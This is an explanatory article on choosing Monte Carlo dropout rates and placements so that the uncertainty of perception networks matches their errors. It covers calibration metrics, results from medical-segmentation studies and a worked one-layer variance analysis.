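# Choosing dropout rates and dropout positions so that a perception network's uncertainty matches its errors

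## What is Monte Carlo dropout, and which settings have to be chosen?

Monte Carlo dropout estimates the uncertainty of a neural network's prediction. The user runs the network several times on the same input, each time with a different random selection of its internal units switched off, and treats disagreement among the outputs as uncertainty. The method needs no second network, which helps explain its popularity. *Towards Trustworthy AI for Glioma Diagnosis* (Mosquera Rojas, van der Voort and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 218 papers on uncertainty in medical image analysis in which Monte Carlo dropout was the most common method.

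Perception networks turn sensor data into a description of a scene, such as which pixels of a brain scan show tumour or how far a robot is from the nearest wall. An uncertainty value beside each prediction can direct a radiologist to the doubtful pixels or make a robot slow down. To be useful, these values have to be high where the errors are and match how often errors occur. Monte Carlo dropout does not guarantee either. Users have to choose the share of units dropped and where in the network to drop them, and both choices affect how much the network's repeated predictions disagree.

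### Dropout as a training technique

A neural network consists of layers of simple units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, applies a non-linear function and passes the result to the next layer. Training adjusts the weights until the predictions fit a set of labelled examples. With few examples and many weights, the network also fits patterns that occur in the sample only by chance, which is called overfitting. *Dropout* (Srivastava, Hinton and colleagues, 2014) introduced a simple way to reduce overfitting. For every training example, the method draws a mask, a random list of zeros and ones with one entry per unit, and multiplies the units' outputs by it. A zero removes the unit for that example. A unit's weights therefore can't depend on a particular other unit being present, and a network with n units becomes a collection of 2ⁿ "thinned" networks that share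 their weights.

In the form that most software now uses, the output $z_j$ of unit j becomes

$$z'_j = \frac{m_j}{1-p}\,z_j, \qquad m_j = 0 \text{ with probability } p, \quad m_j = 1 \text{ with probability } 1-p,$$

where p is the dropout rate. Dividing by 1 − p keeps the unit's average output the same as it would be without dropout. In ordinary use dropout stops once training ends. The full network then gives a single answer, which approximates the average over all the thinned networks and carries no trace of how far they differ.

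Papers differ on whether p is the probability of keeping a unit or of dropping it (setting it to zero). Srivastava and colleagues use p for the probability of keeping a unit, as does *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (Gal and Ghahramani, 2015). *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?* (Kendall and Gal, 2017) uses it for the probability of dropping one, as does the *Dropout* documentation for PyTorch, a widely used programming library. A p of 0.2 under one convention is therefore 0.8 under the other. In every formula below, p is the probability of dropping a unit.

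The value 0.5 is also PyTorch's default. Srivastava and colleagues reported that dropping half the hidden units seemed close to optimal for a wide range of networks and tasks, and that dropping 20% of the inputs often worked best. They judged this by accuracy on new data, so their results don't show whether 0.5 gives good uncertainty estimates.

### The sampling procedure

Monte Carlo dropout leaves the masks on at prediction time. For one input the procedure runs as follows:

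1. Draw a fresh mask for every layer that has dropout.
2. Run the network once with those masks and store the output. This is one forward pass.
3. Repeat until there are T outputs.
4. Average them to get the prediction, and compute their spread to get the uncertainty.

When the output is a number, such as a distance, the prediction and its spread are

$$\bar y = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\hat y_t, \qquad \text{spread} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\hat y_t^{\,2} - \bar y^{\,2},$$

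where $\hat y_t$ is the output of pass t. (Many programs divide by T − 1 instead of T when they compute the variance, which removes a small bias.)

When the output is a set of class probabilities, most studies use entropy, a measure that is zero when one class has all the probability and largest when every class has the same. Wong, Sarikaya and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence is Not Reliability*, give the formulas for a single point of a brain scan that either is or is not tumour. Let $p^{(t)}$ be the tumour probability in pass t, $\bar p$ the average over the passes, and $h(q) = -q\log q - (1-q)\log(1-q)$ the entropy of a probability q. Then

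$$H_{\text{pred}} = h(\bar p), \qquad H_{\text{exp}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} h\big(p^{(t)}\big), \qquad MI = H_{\text{pred}} - H_{\text{exp}}.$$

The predictive entropy $H_{\text{pred}}$ is the total uncertainty. The expected entropy $H_{\text{exp}}$ is the average uncertainty within a pass. The mutual information MI is the difference, $H_{\text{pred}} - H_{\text{exp}}$, and comes entirely from disagreement between passes.

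Suppose four passes give one pixel tumour probabilities of 0.90, 0.60, 0.80 and 0.50. The average is 0.70, so the pixel counts as tumour. The deviations from the average are 0.20, −0.10, 0.10 and −0.20. Their squares sum to 0.10, and dividing by T − 1 = 3 gives a variance of 0.033. With natural logarithms, the entropy of 0.70 is 0.611, close to the maximum of 0.693. The entropies of the four passes are 0.325, 0.673, 0.500 and 0.693, with an average of 0.548. Subtracting this average from 0.611 gives a mutual information of 0.063. The table compares this pixel (A) with two invented neighbours that have the same average probability.

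| Pixel | Four passes | Average | Variance | Predictive entropy | Expected entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90, 0.60, 0.80, 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.033 | 0.611 | 0.548 | 0.063 |
| B | 0.70, 0.70, 0.70, 0.70 | 0.70 | 0 | 0.611 | 0.611 | 0 |
| C | 0.95, 0.95, 0.85, 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.190 | 0.611 | 0.255 | 0.356 |

The three pixels have the same predictive entropy but different variance and mutual information. Two studies that both report "the uncertainty" may therefore be reporting quite different quantities.

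### Epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty

Pixels B and C illustrate the distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the data, such as a blurred boundary, and more training data does not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about the model, which more data should reduce. In street scenes, Kendall and Gal found high aleatoric uncertainty along the outlines of objects and for objects far from the camera. Epistemic uncertainty was high on visually difficult pixels, including a footpath that their network failed to segment, where aleatoric uncertainty did not rise.

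By convention, expected entropy stands for the aleatoric part and mutual information for the epistemic part. For numerical outputs Kendall and Gal let the network produce a second value, its own estimate $\hat\sigma_t^2$ of the noise in the data, and add the average of those estimates to the spread between passes:

$$\text{Var}(y) \approx \underbrace{\frac{1}{T}\sum_t \hat y_t^{\,2} - \bar y^{\,2}}_{\text{epistemic}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{T}\sum_t \hat\sigma_t^2}_{\text{aleatoric}}.$$

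These formulas may not cleanly separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. At a dropout rate of zero, all passes agree, so the epistemic term is zero for every input, even one unlike anything in the training data. The term measures sensitivity to the chosen dropout masks, and it reflects gaps in what the network has learned only as far as that sensitivity does. The practical benefit of separating the two is also unclear. Mosquera Rojas and colleagues computed both parts for a network that outlines gliomas, a type of brain tumour, and predicts their genetic features and grade. The aleatoric part dominated in the predictions of tumour features and the epistemic part in the outlines, but splitting the total did not consistently help to detect errors.

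### The Bayesian reading

Gal and Ghahramani provided the justification for treating the spread as model uncertainty. In Bayesian statistics, one keeps a probability distribution over all the sets of weights that the training data leave plausible (the posterior) and averages the predictions over it. Nobody can compute that distribution exactly for a neural network, so Gal and Ghahramani replaced it with a simpler one, in which each weight matrix is a fixed matrix with randomly chosen columns set to zero. They showed that ordinary dropout training with a penalty on large weights brings this simpler distribution as close as it can get to the posterior of a related statistical model, the deep Gaussian process. Drawing a mask therefore amounts to drawing a set of weights from the approximate distribution, and T passes are T draws. Because the dropout rate is part of that distribution's definition,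 fixing the rate in advance partly determines the uncertainty estimate. Pim and Pryer (2026), in *Multi-level Monte Carlo Dropout for Efficient Uncertainty Quantification*, name the rate and the architecture among the possible causes of a badly calibrated result.

### The network and its settings

Most image networks in this literature have an encoder-decoder design. The standard example is the U-Net, which Ronneberger, Fischer and Brox (2015) built for biomedical images. At each step, its encoder applies a pair of convolutions (small filters that slide across the image), then halves the resolution and doubles the number of feature channels (maps of where each learned feature occurs in the image). The decoder restores the resolution step by step, and at each step it appends the encoder's feature maps from the same level to preserve fine detail. A last convolution turns the features at each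 pixel into class scores. The network has 23 convolutional layers, and Ronneberger and colleagues put dropout only at the end of the encoder, as a training aid.

Anyone who wants uncertainty from such a network has to choose the dropout rate, which layers have dropout, what a mask removes, and how many passes to run. The rate may be the same everywhere or differ from layer to layer. If dropout may follow any of the U-Net's first 22 convolutions, there are more than four million possible placements, not counting the choice of rates. A mask can remove single values or whole channels, and Gal and Ghahramani's theory also covers variants that delete individual weights or multiply units by random noise.

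Published studies combine these settings in very different ways. Wong and colleagues removed whole channels at a rate of 0.2 and made 20 passes per patient. *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (2026) also describes dropping whole channels, but only in a single layer between the decoder and the final convolution.

### What more passes can and cannot do

The number of passes is the only setting with a simple theory. Pim and Pryer prove that the average of T passes has a sampling variance of σ²/T, where σ² is the variance that an infinite number of passes would show. The average's typical error is therefore σ/√T, so four times as many passes halve it. For pixel A, taking σ as 0.18, the typical error is about 0.09 after four passes and 0.018 after a hundred.

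The spread is harder to estimate than the average because its error, which also shrinks with the square root of T, starts out larger. If the outputs are normally distributed, Pim and Pryer's formula implies a relative error of √(2/(T−1)) in the estimated variance, which is 26% at 30 passes and 14% at 100. A map of the spread built from 30 passes is therefore rather noisy from pixel to pixel, even where its average over a region is steady.

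Running more passes makes the variance estimate more precise but doesn't change its expected value. In the T − 1 version, that value is σ² whether T is 5 or 500, and σ² depends on the trained weights, the dropout rate and the placement. If the chosen rate makes the spread half as wide as the errors warrant, running a thousand passes won't correct it. Entropy and mutual information are slightly different because their estimates are too low on average when there are few passes. For small spreads, the shortfall in mutual information is about one part in T, or 5% at 20 passes, so it soon stops mattering as T grows.

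Experimental results agree with the arithmetic. Mosquera Rojas and colleagues varied the number of passes, T, from 10 to 100 and the dropout rate from 0.2 to 0.6. Average uncertainty levelled off at roughly 20 to 30 passes, but all three measures generally kept rising with the dropout rate. *Active learning with MaskAL reduces annotation effort for training Mask R-CNN* (2021) compared certainty scores at three dropout rates with their values after 100 passes. The gaps were largest below 10 passes, shrank gradually up to 40 and then stayed about constant. Networks that generate images seem to need more passes, since *Visual Analysis of Prediction Uncertainty in Neural Networks for Deep Image Synthesis* (2024) puts the plateau at about 100. *Calibrated and uncertain?* (2025) used 200 passes for its classifiers and reports no significant change with 50 or 500.

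Computation grows in proportion to T, the number of passes. Gal and Ghahramani point out that the passes can run in parallel and take no longer than a single pass, but this requires hardware that can run them all at once. A robot's onboard computer may not have that capacity.

### Keeping the other layers still

Batch normalisation layers, which many networks contain, can spoil the uncertainty measurement. These layers rescale each feature by a mean and a variance. During training, they calculate both from the small batch of examples being processed. For prediction, they switch to fixed averages stored during training, partly because, as *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) explains, the noise from small batches is no longer desirable and there may be only one input to process.

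Libraries such as PyTorch control both dropout and batch normalisation layers through a common training or evaluation mode, and dropout does nothing in evaluation mode. Putting the entire network into training mode turns dropout back on, but it also makes batch normalisation use batch statistics again, so the output for one image depends on which other images are in its batch. This second source of randomness is strong enough that Teye and colleagues (2018) built a separate uncertainty method on it in *Bayesian Uncertainty Estimation for Batch Normalized Deep Networks*. When included by accident, it changes the spread of the outputs in a way that the dropout rate does not control. Switching on only the dropout layers and leaving normalisation in evaluation mode, as Wong and colleagues did, avoids this problem.

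### Who chooses, and what a bad choice costs

Verdoja and Kyrki (2021) write in *Notes on the Behavior of MC Dropout* that, in practical applications, choices about where to insert dropout layers, how many to use and at what rate are "often either empirically made or set a priori", which may give suboptimal results. Their examples include Bayesian SegNet, an early encoder-decoder network with Monte Carlo dropout, and their own robot navigation system. They add that the spread of the predictions is not automatically calibrated, so the user has to adjust the dropout rate to calibrate it.

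When a network's uncertainty is too low, its errors can go unnoticed. *Uncertainty-Aware Post-Hoc Calibration* (Gharoun, Khorshidi and colleagues, 2025) describes a common arrangement in which a human reviews every case above some uncertainty threshold, so a wrong prediction with low uncertainty is never reviewed. Wong and colleagues note that in glioma surgery, mislabelled tumour margins affect how much tissue the surgeon removes, and errors in the contrast-enhancing part of the tumour carry over into the assessment of treatment. On the road, the harm can be immediate. Kendall and Gal cite the first death in a car with an assisted driving system, in May 2016, when the perception system mistook the white side of a trailer for bright sky. They suggest that a high uncertainty on that prediction might have led to a better decision, which is plausible but can't be tested.

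Too much uncertainty also causes problems. *Rate-In* (Zeevi, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2024) shows prostate scans on which a high constant dropout rate spreads uncertainty over the whole image and hides the tissue boundaries that a clinician should check. A robot that brakes for every uncertain pixel would be safe but slow to finish its work, and its operators would soon be tempted to raise the threshold until the warnings stopped.

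## How is the match between uncertainty and error measured?

Judging a dropout setting means comparing its uncertainty with the network's errors, which can be done in several ways. One can check whether the probability averaged over the passes matches how often the class occurs, whether the spread between passes matches the size of the errors, or whether wrong pixels have higher uncertainty than correct ones. A network can pass one of these checks and fail the others. For instance, any measure based on the average probability treats pixels A, B and C in the earlier table alike.

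### Calibration of the averaged probability

If a network is calibrated, about 80% of the pixels to which it gives a tumour probability of 0.8 are tumour. Checking this requires groups of pixels, because a single pixel either is tumour or is not. A reliability diagram groups the pixels into bins by predicted probability, usually 10 to 20 bins of equal width. For each bin, it plots the share of pixels that are tumour against the mean predicted probability. The predicted probabilities are too high where the points fall below the diagonal and too low where they fall above it.

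The expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{B}\frac{n_b}{N}\,\lvert \bar p_b - a_b\rvert,$$

where $n_b$ is the number of pixels in bin b, N the total number, $\bar p_b$ the mean predicted probability in the bin and $a_b$ the share of its pixels that are tumour. Since each bin counts in proportion to its size, the very confident predictions that fill most of an image dominate the result. For this reason Barfoot, Garcia-Peraza-Herrera and colleagues (2025), in *Average Calibration Losses for Reliable Uncertainty in Medical Image Segmentation*, also use the average calibration error, which gives every bin the same weight, and the maximum calibration error, which is the largest gap in any bin. Both are more sensitive to the uncertain pixels at tissue boundaries, but also to chance in bins that hold only a few pixels.

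Definitions of ECE vary. Wong and colleagues define $a_b$ as the share of voxels (the three-dimensional pixels of a scan) that are tumour, while *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* defines it as the share that the network classified correctly. The second definition puts tumour probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9 in the same bin, since both mean 90% confidence in the predicted class. Suppose 20% of the voxels at 0.1 are tumour and 100% of those at 0.9 are. The tumour probabilities are too low by 0.1 in both groups, but accuracy is 80% in the first group and 100% in the second. If the groups are equally large, their average accuracy is 90%, which matches the confidence, so the calibration error under the second definition is zero.

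A low ECE does not make a prediction informative. If 2% of all voxels are tumour, a network that outputs 0.02 everywhere has an ECE of zero and finds nothing. The negative log-likelihood (NLL) avoids this problem:

$$\text{NLL} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[y_i\log \bar p_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-\bar p_i)\big],$$

where $y_i$ is 1 for tumour and 0 otherwise. A tumour voxel with a predicted probability of 0.4 adds 0.92 to the sum, and one with 0.01 adds 4.6, so confident mistakes are expensive. On average NLL is lowest when the predicted probabilities equal the true ones. It combines accuracy and calibration, however, so a lower NLL after a change of dropout rate doesn't show which of the two improved.

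### Calibration of the spread

For numerical outputs such as distances, the spread has a direct test. If $s_i$ is the predicted standard deviation for example i, and the errors are normally distributed, the interval $\bar y_i \pm 1.96\,s_i$ should contain the true value 95% of the time. Interval coverage is the share of test examples for which it does:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\big[\,\lvert y_i-\bar y_i\rvert \le 1.96\,s_i\,\big],$$

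where the bracket counts 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. A spread half as wide as the errors warrant gives a coverage of about 67% instead of 95%. The variance $s_i^2$ should be the total of the epistemic and aleatoric parts, since the errors contain both. Coverage also needs a companion measure of interval width, because a robot that reports the same very wide interval for every distance can reach 95% without distinguishing easy measurements from hard ones. NLL can do both jobs. For a normal distribution, each example contributes

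$$\tfrac12\log(2\pi s_i^2)+\frac{(y_i-\bar y_i)^2}{2s_i^2},$$

in which the first term penalises a wide spread and the second an error that is large for the spread.

The test is less direct for class probabilities. The spread should indicate how far the averaged probability may be from the true one, but a real pixel has only a label, not a known true probability. *Calibrated and uncertain?* therefore uses synthetic data, for which the true class probability is known at every point. Monte Carlo dropout gave reasonably calibrated averages where training data were plentiful, but far from the training data it gave probabilities near 1 with a spread near zero. Calibration averaged over the ordinary test set barely reflected failures in regions with little training data, because few test points lie there.

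The uncertainty calibration error (UCE) is a common substitute. It bins pixels by an uncertainty score between 0 and 1 and compares the score with the error rate:

$$\text{UCE} = \sum_{b=1}^{B}\frac{n_b}{N}\,\lvert \bar u_b - e_b\rvert,$$

where $\bar u_b$ is the mean uncertainty in bin b and $e_b$ the share of its pixels that the network got wrong. The choice of score matters here, because most scores are not on the scale of an error rate. A pixel with a calibrated probability of 0.9 is wrong 10% of the time, but its entropy is 47% of the maximum. If the score is entropy divided by its maximum, this pixel contributes a gap of 0.37 although its probability is exactly right. Choosing a dropout rate to minimise that kind of UCE can therefore push good probabilities too close to 0 and 1.

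### Ranking errors above correct pixels

Error-detection AUROC ignores the size of the uncertainty and uses only its order. It is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong pixel has higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen correct one:

$$\text{AUROC} = P(u_{\text{wrong}} > u_{\text{correct}}) + \tfrac12 P(u_{\text{wrong}} = u_{\text{correct}}).$$

An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means perfect separation. Halving every uncertainty value leaves the AUROC unchanged, so it can't show whether the values are too low.

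A large, easy background can inflate the AUROC. Suppose that 97% of the correctly classified voxels lie far from the tumour and have almost no uncertainty, so every error ranks above them. Suppose also that uncertainty near the tumour is random, so errors rank above the remaining 3% only half the time. The AUROC is then 0.97 × 1 + 0.03 × 0.5 = 0.985, although the uncertainty map is useless near the tumour, the only place a radiologist would consult it. Camarasa, Bos and colleagues (2021) instead use the area under the precision-recall curve in *A Quantitative Comparison of Epistemic Uncertainty Maps Applied to Multi-Class Segmentation*. Precision is the share of flagged voxels that are wrong, and recall is the share of wrong voxels that the threshold flags. Easy background voxels don't affect either measure, because no sensible threshold would flag them.

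A high AUROC is evidence that the spread between passes predicts errors only if the score measures that spread, as mutual information and variance do. With two classes, predictive entropy depends only on the averaged probability, so an AUROC computed from it tests the average. Entropy can also be computed for a network without dropout, which makes that network the natural baseline. *Assessing Reliability and Challenges of Uncertainty Estimations for Medical Image Segmentation* (Jungo and Reyes, 2019) includes this baseline and measures the overlap between the wrong voxels and those above an uncertainty threshold. On brain tumours, the overlap was 0.432 for the entropy of a single pass without dropout and 0.433 after averaging 20 passes at a low dropout rate.

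### Whose errors count

Monte Carlo dropout averages the predictions from several passes with dropout on, but many systems take the segmentation from the full network, without dropout, and use the dropout passes only for the uncertainty map. The two predictions can contain different errors, so the measured match depends on which one is evaluated. Suppose the full network gives a tumour voxel a probability of 0.52, while the dropout passes average 0.47. At a threshold of 0.5, the full network labels the voxel correctly and the average does not. High uncertainty at that voxel therefore counts as a false alarm if the full network's prediction is evaluated, and as a successful warning if the average is.

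Averaging sometimes makes little difference. Wong and colleagues found that it changed the mean Dice coefficient, the overlap between predicted and reference segmentation, by less than 0.01. On retinal vessels, however, *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* reports that a single pass without dropout had a Dice coefficient of 0.736 and an ECE of 0.245, while the average of 30 passes had 0.763 and 0.035. An evaluation of the averaged segmentation therefore doesn't apply to a clinic that displays the single-pass one.

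### Pooling over patients and regions

Calibration errors with opposite signs cancel when voxels are pooled across patients. Take two patients with equally many voxels, all with a predicted tumour probability of 0.8. In one patient 60% of the voxels are tumour, and in the other 100%. Across both patients 80% are tumour, so the pooled ECE is zero even though the predicted probability is unreliable for each patient. Computed separately, the ECE is |0.8 − 0.6| = 0.2 for the first patient and |0.8 − 1.0| = 0.2 for the second, so the average is 0.2.

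Jungo and Reyes found this pattern in real data. Their networks looked well calibrated over the whole dataset, but they were underconfident for about 28% of the brain tumour patients and overconfident for 32%. For photographs of skin lesions, the shares were 46% and 18%. *Post Training Uncertainty Calibration of Deep Networks For Medical Image Segmentation* (2020) therefore averages ECE over patients and examines how individual patients are distributed in the bins of the calibration curve. Barfoot and colleagues similarly plot a histogram of the observed frequencies in individual images for each probability bin.

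Chance alone makes ECE per patient positive, because absolute gaps can't cancel. In a bin of 25 independent voxels with a true frequency of 0.8, the observed frequency typically differs from the true one by about 0.06. Very small structures therefore need wider bins or a comparison with the gap expected by chance.

A large, well-calibrated background can also hide poor calibration in a small region. If the ECE is 0.2 on the 2% of voxels in and around a tumour, and the network is perfectly calibrated on the background, the ECE over the whole image is at most 0.02 × 0.2 + 0.98 × 0 = 0.004. For the network without dropout at prediction time, Jungo and Reyes report an ECE of 0.9% on brain scans and 7.3% on skin photographs. They attribute the difference to the larger background of the scans. ECE values are therefore hard to compare between datasets, or between different croppings of the same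 dataset.

### Equal AUROC, different calibration: the study by Wong and colleagues

Wong and colleagues tested whether a good ranking can coexist with bad calibration in a region that matters for treatment. They evaluated two networks on 126 patients from BraTS21, a public collection of brain tumour scans. They injected dropout into SegResNet, a ready-made network, by switching it on only at prediction time. They trained the other network, UNet-Res, themselves with dropout. Both networks used a dropout rate of 0.2 and 20 passes. The enhancing tumour is the part that lights up with a contrast agent.

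| | SegResNet | UNet-Res |
|---|---|---|
| Dice, whole tumour | 0.853 | 0.885 |
| Dice, tumour core | 0.918 | 0.756 |
| Dice, enhancing tumour | 0.918 | 0.714 |
| ECE, whole tumour | 0.232 | 0.091 |
| ECE, enhancing tumour | 0.170 | 0.915 |
| Mean entropy, enhancing tumour | 0.336 | 0.054 |
| AUROC, entropy | 0.977 | 0.975 |
| AUROC, mutual information | 0.981 | 0.969 |

The AUROC values are nearly equal, but the ECE on enhancing tumour differs by a factor of five. Wong and colleagues conclude that UNet-Res is severely overconfident on enhancing tumour and that neither Dice nor AUROC would have revealed this. With SegResNet, patients with higher entropy tended to have larger errors in the enhancing tumour, whereas with UNet-Res the entropy stayed near zero even for patients with a Dice error above 40%.

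The ECE of 0.915 doesn't fit the other results, though. Wong and colleagues describe a flat reliability curve, with about 40% of the voxels being enhancing tumour at every predicted probability from 0.1 to 0.9. Even if the curve stayed flat up to a probability of 1, the gap between predicted probability and observed frequency could not exceed 0.6.

Larger gaps could come from how they selected voxels. To exclude the background, they scored only voxels with an averaged probability above 0.1 or a tumour label. Every scored voxel below 0.1 is therefore tumour, so the observed frequency in the lowest bins is always 1 and the gap is at least 0.9, even for a perfectly calibrated network. If all other gaps are at most 0.6, an ECE of 0.915 requires at least 79% of the scored voxels to be tumour to which the network assigned a probability below 0.1. A network that missed so much tumour could not reach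 a Dice coefficient of 0.714.

The conflict doesn't depend on the shape of the curve. Averaging within a bin can only reduce differences, so the ECE can't exceed the mean distance between a voxel's predicted probability and its label. With the usual cut-off of 0.5, that distance is at most 0.5 for a correct voxel and at most 1 for a wrong one. A mean of 0.915 therefore requires at least 83% of the scored voxels to be wrong. The scored voxels include everything that is tumour or that the network calls tumour. Even if the remaining 17% are all correctly found tumour, the Dice coefficient over all patients together is at most

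$$\frac{2\times 0.17}{2\times 0.17+0.83}\approx 0.29.$$

The reported 0.714 is an average over patients, and the pooled value could be lower if the network did worst on the largest tumours. But the standard deviation between patients was only 0.117, so a much lower pooled value would require a few patients on whom the network failed to have a very large part of all the enhancing tumour, which is unlikely. Probabilities close to zero almost everywhere would explain both the ECE and the low entropy, but they would also bring the Dice coefficient close to zero. A mix-up of output channels in the calibration analysis could be the cause, but we can't confirm or rule this out from the published numbers. Repeating the analysis with probability thresholds from 0.05 to 0.30 gave an ECE between 0.888 and 0.948, but this check keeps every labelled tumour voxel in the sample, so it doesn't remove the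 problem.

The study's main point holds without the disputed figure. For the whole tumour, the ECE was 0.232 for SegResNet and 0.091 for UNet-Res, although the two models had nearly the same AUROC. The results also support using entropy to select patients for review. The median whole-tumour Dice coefficient was 0.835 in the quarter of patients with the highest SegResNet entropy and 0.925 in the quarter with the lowest. The entropy results for enhancing tumour need more caution because they may come from the same faulty probabilities.

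The comparison provides little evidence about dropout settings, because both networks used the same dropout rate and they differ in architecture, training and whether they had dropout during training. SegResNet's Dice coefficient on enhancing tumour is also well above the 0.791 that its publishers reported on BraTS 2018. Later editions of BraTS reuse earlier cases, so some test patients may have been in SegResNet's training data, although Wong and colleagues state that there was no leakage.

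### Why the measure can decide which setting looks best

The right measure depends on the use. For a radiologist who has time to check 5% of each scan, only the ranking of pixels by uncertainty matters. But a robot that must stop when the chance of a collision exceeds 1% needs a correct probability. If a change of dropout rate doubles every uncertainty value, the radiologist is unaffected, but the robot's stopping rule may become unusable.

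Jungo and Reyes compared two dropout settings on skin lesions, a rate of 0.05 after every convolution and a rate of 0.5 at fewer positions around the network's changes of resolution. The overlap between uncertainty and error was 0.428 for both, so it did not distinguish the settings, but the ECE was 7.4% with the lower rate and 8.8% with the higher rate.

The reverse also happens. *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* compares Monte Carlo dropout with test-time augmentation, which runs the network on flipped and rotated copies of the image. Both had an ECE of 0.035, but the AUROC was 0.722 for dropout and 0.881 for augmentation. (A separate comparison in the same paper gives dropout 0.838 with the same number of passes, so the size of the advantage is unclear.)

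Corrections after training can erase differences in ECE. Mukhoti and Gal (2018), in *Evaluating Bayesian Deep Learning Methods for Semantic Segmentation*, trained networks on street scenes with a fixed dropout rate of 0.5 and with Concrete dropout, which learns the rates during training. After temperature scaling, which adjusts the network's confidence with a single number, the ECE was 0.0161 for the fixed rate and 0.0165 for the learned rates. They also divided each image into patches of 4 × 4 pixels and called a patch uncertain if its mean uncertainty exceeded the average on validation data. With entropy as the uncertainty score, 89.6% of the inaccurate patches were uncertain for the fixed rate and 91.4% for the learned rates. With mutual information, these shares fell to 67.2% and 70.7%, so the choice of score had a larger effect than the choice of dropout rate. However, switching from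 entropy to mutual information raised the share of all patches that were either accurate and certain or inaccurate and uncertain, from 78.6% to 82.7% for the fixed rate.

Across 144 networks with dropout rates from 0.1 to 0.9, Camarasa and colleagues found that two measures ranked four kinds of uncertainty map in opposite orders. They computed all four maps for each tissue class from the same passes. The entropy of the averaged probability, taken as one class against all others, ranked first on the precision-recall measure and last on a score from the BraTS challenge. The entropy of the distribution of probabilities across passes ranked last on the precision-recall measure and first on the BraTS score. The researchers attribute the reversal to the BraTS score's sensitivity to calibration. However, their version of the score sums results over each map's own range of values, so multiplying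 a map by two would double its score. Part of the reversal may therefore come from differences in the maps' scales.

Changing the dropout rate changes a network's errors as well as its uncertainty, which complicates all these comparisons. Suppose a network makes 100 errors and has an AUROC of 0.80 for detecting them. A higher dropout rate adds 100 errors that are easy to detect, with an AUROC of 0.98 for these errors alone, and leaves the rest nearly unchanged. The overall AUROC rises to 0.89, although the network makes twice as many errors.

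## Why does the dropout rate set the size of the uncertainty?

Verdoja and Kyrki analyse a network small enough to solve by hand, which shows how the dropout rate affects the spread between passes. The network has no input and a single layer of K units. Each unit outputs 1 and has one weight, and the network outputs the weighted sum. Training fits this output to a list of target values, and the best single prediction is their mean, μ.

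### The variance of a one-layer network

With dropout, the output is $f = \sum_k m_k w_k$, where $w_k$ is the weight of unit k and the mask entry $m_k$ is 0 with probability p. (This version leaves out the usual division by 1 − p. Training makes up for it with larger weights, so the outputs are the same either way.) At the optimum all weights have the same value w, because for a given sum, equal weights have the smallest sum of squares and therefore the smallest variance. The number of surviving units follows a binomial distribution, which gives

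$$\mathbb{E}[f] = K(1-p)\,w, \qquad \text{Var}[f] = K p(1-p)\,w^2.$$

Training minimises the squared error, averaged over masks and targets. That average is the variance of f, plus the squared distance between the mean of f and μ, plus the variance of the targets, which no choice of w can change. Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives

$$w = \frac{\mu}{K(1-p)+p}, \qquad \text{Var}[f] = \frac{K p(1-p)\,\mu^2}{\big(K(1-p)+p\big)^2} \approx \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{\mu^2}{K},$$

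where the approximation holds for large K.

Training can't remove this variance, because smaller weights would also pull the mean output away from μ. For example, with 500 units and a rate of 0.5, a pass keeps 250 units on average, with a standard deviation of about 11. The output therefore varies by about 4.5% from pass to pass, and only changing the rate or the number of units would change that percentage. Training does reduce the variance slightly by making the mean output a little too low, at 9.98 when μ is 10.

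The variance depends on the dropout rate, the width of the layer and the size of the output. It is proportional to p/(1 − p), so raising the rate from 0.1 to 0.5 multiplies it by nine. It is also proportional to the square of μ. The formula doesn't include the number of training examples or the noise in them.

Verdoja and Kyrki checked this by training networks with 500 units on 3,200 targets with a mean of 10. The targets had a standard deviation of 1 in one dataset and 10 in the other. For comparison, the last column of the table adds the actual uncertainty in the mean after 3,200 measurements, which is the noise variance divided by 3,200.

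| Dropout rate | Noise in targets (standard deviation) | Variance from formula | Variance in trained network | Variance of the estimated mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.050 | 0.058 | 0.0003 |
| 0.2 | 10 | 0.050 | 0.076 | 0.031 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.199 | 0.214 | 0.0003 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 0.199 | 0.249 | 0.031 |

The trained networks roughly follow the formula, with variances 7% to 52% above it. Verdoja and Kyrki attribute the differences to sampling noise, but they used a million passes, which leaves a sampling error of only about 0.14%. Unequal weights are a likelier cause. A remaining standard deviation among the weights of about 0.01 after training on the cleaner targets, and a little under 0.02 after training on the noisier ones, would explain the excess at both dropout rates. Noise in the data may thus have affected the output variance by leaving the weights uneven, but a hundredfold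 increase in noise variance raised the output variance by only 16% to 31%.

At a dropout rate of 0.2, the formula's variance is 160 times the real uncertainty about the mean for the cleaner dataset and 1.6 times for the noisier one. The two datasets have the same mean and size, but matching the real uncertainty would take a dropout rate of about 0.0016 for the cleaner one and about 0.135 for the noisier one.

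### Why a copied rate means little

Solving the approximate formula for p gives the rate that produces a wanted variance v:

$$p = \frac{Kv}{\mu^2 + Kv}.$$

Suppose a network's output is 10 and its errors have a standard deviation of 0.3, so the variance from dropout should be 0.09. The dropout rate then needs to be about 0.31 with 500 units and about 0.47 with 1,000. Someone who used 0.31 in the wider network would get half the intended variance. If the output were 20 instead of 10, the 500-unit network would need a rate of only 0.10. Readers therefore can't infer much about their own network's uncertainty from a paper's advice to use a rate of 0.2 or 0.5.

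Gal (2016) gives similar practical advice for much deeper networks in *Uncertainty in Deep Learning*. He writes that larger models need a larger dropout rate, and that for a model of fixed size, a smaller rate lowers the uncertainty.

### Networks with hidden layers

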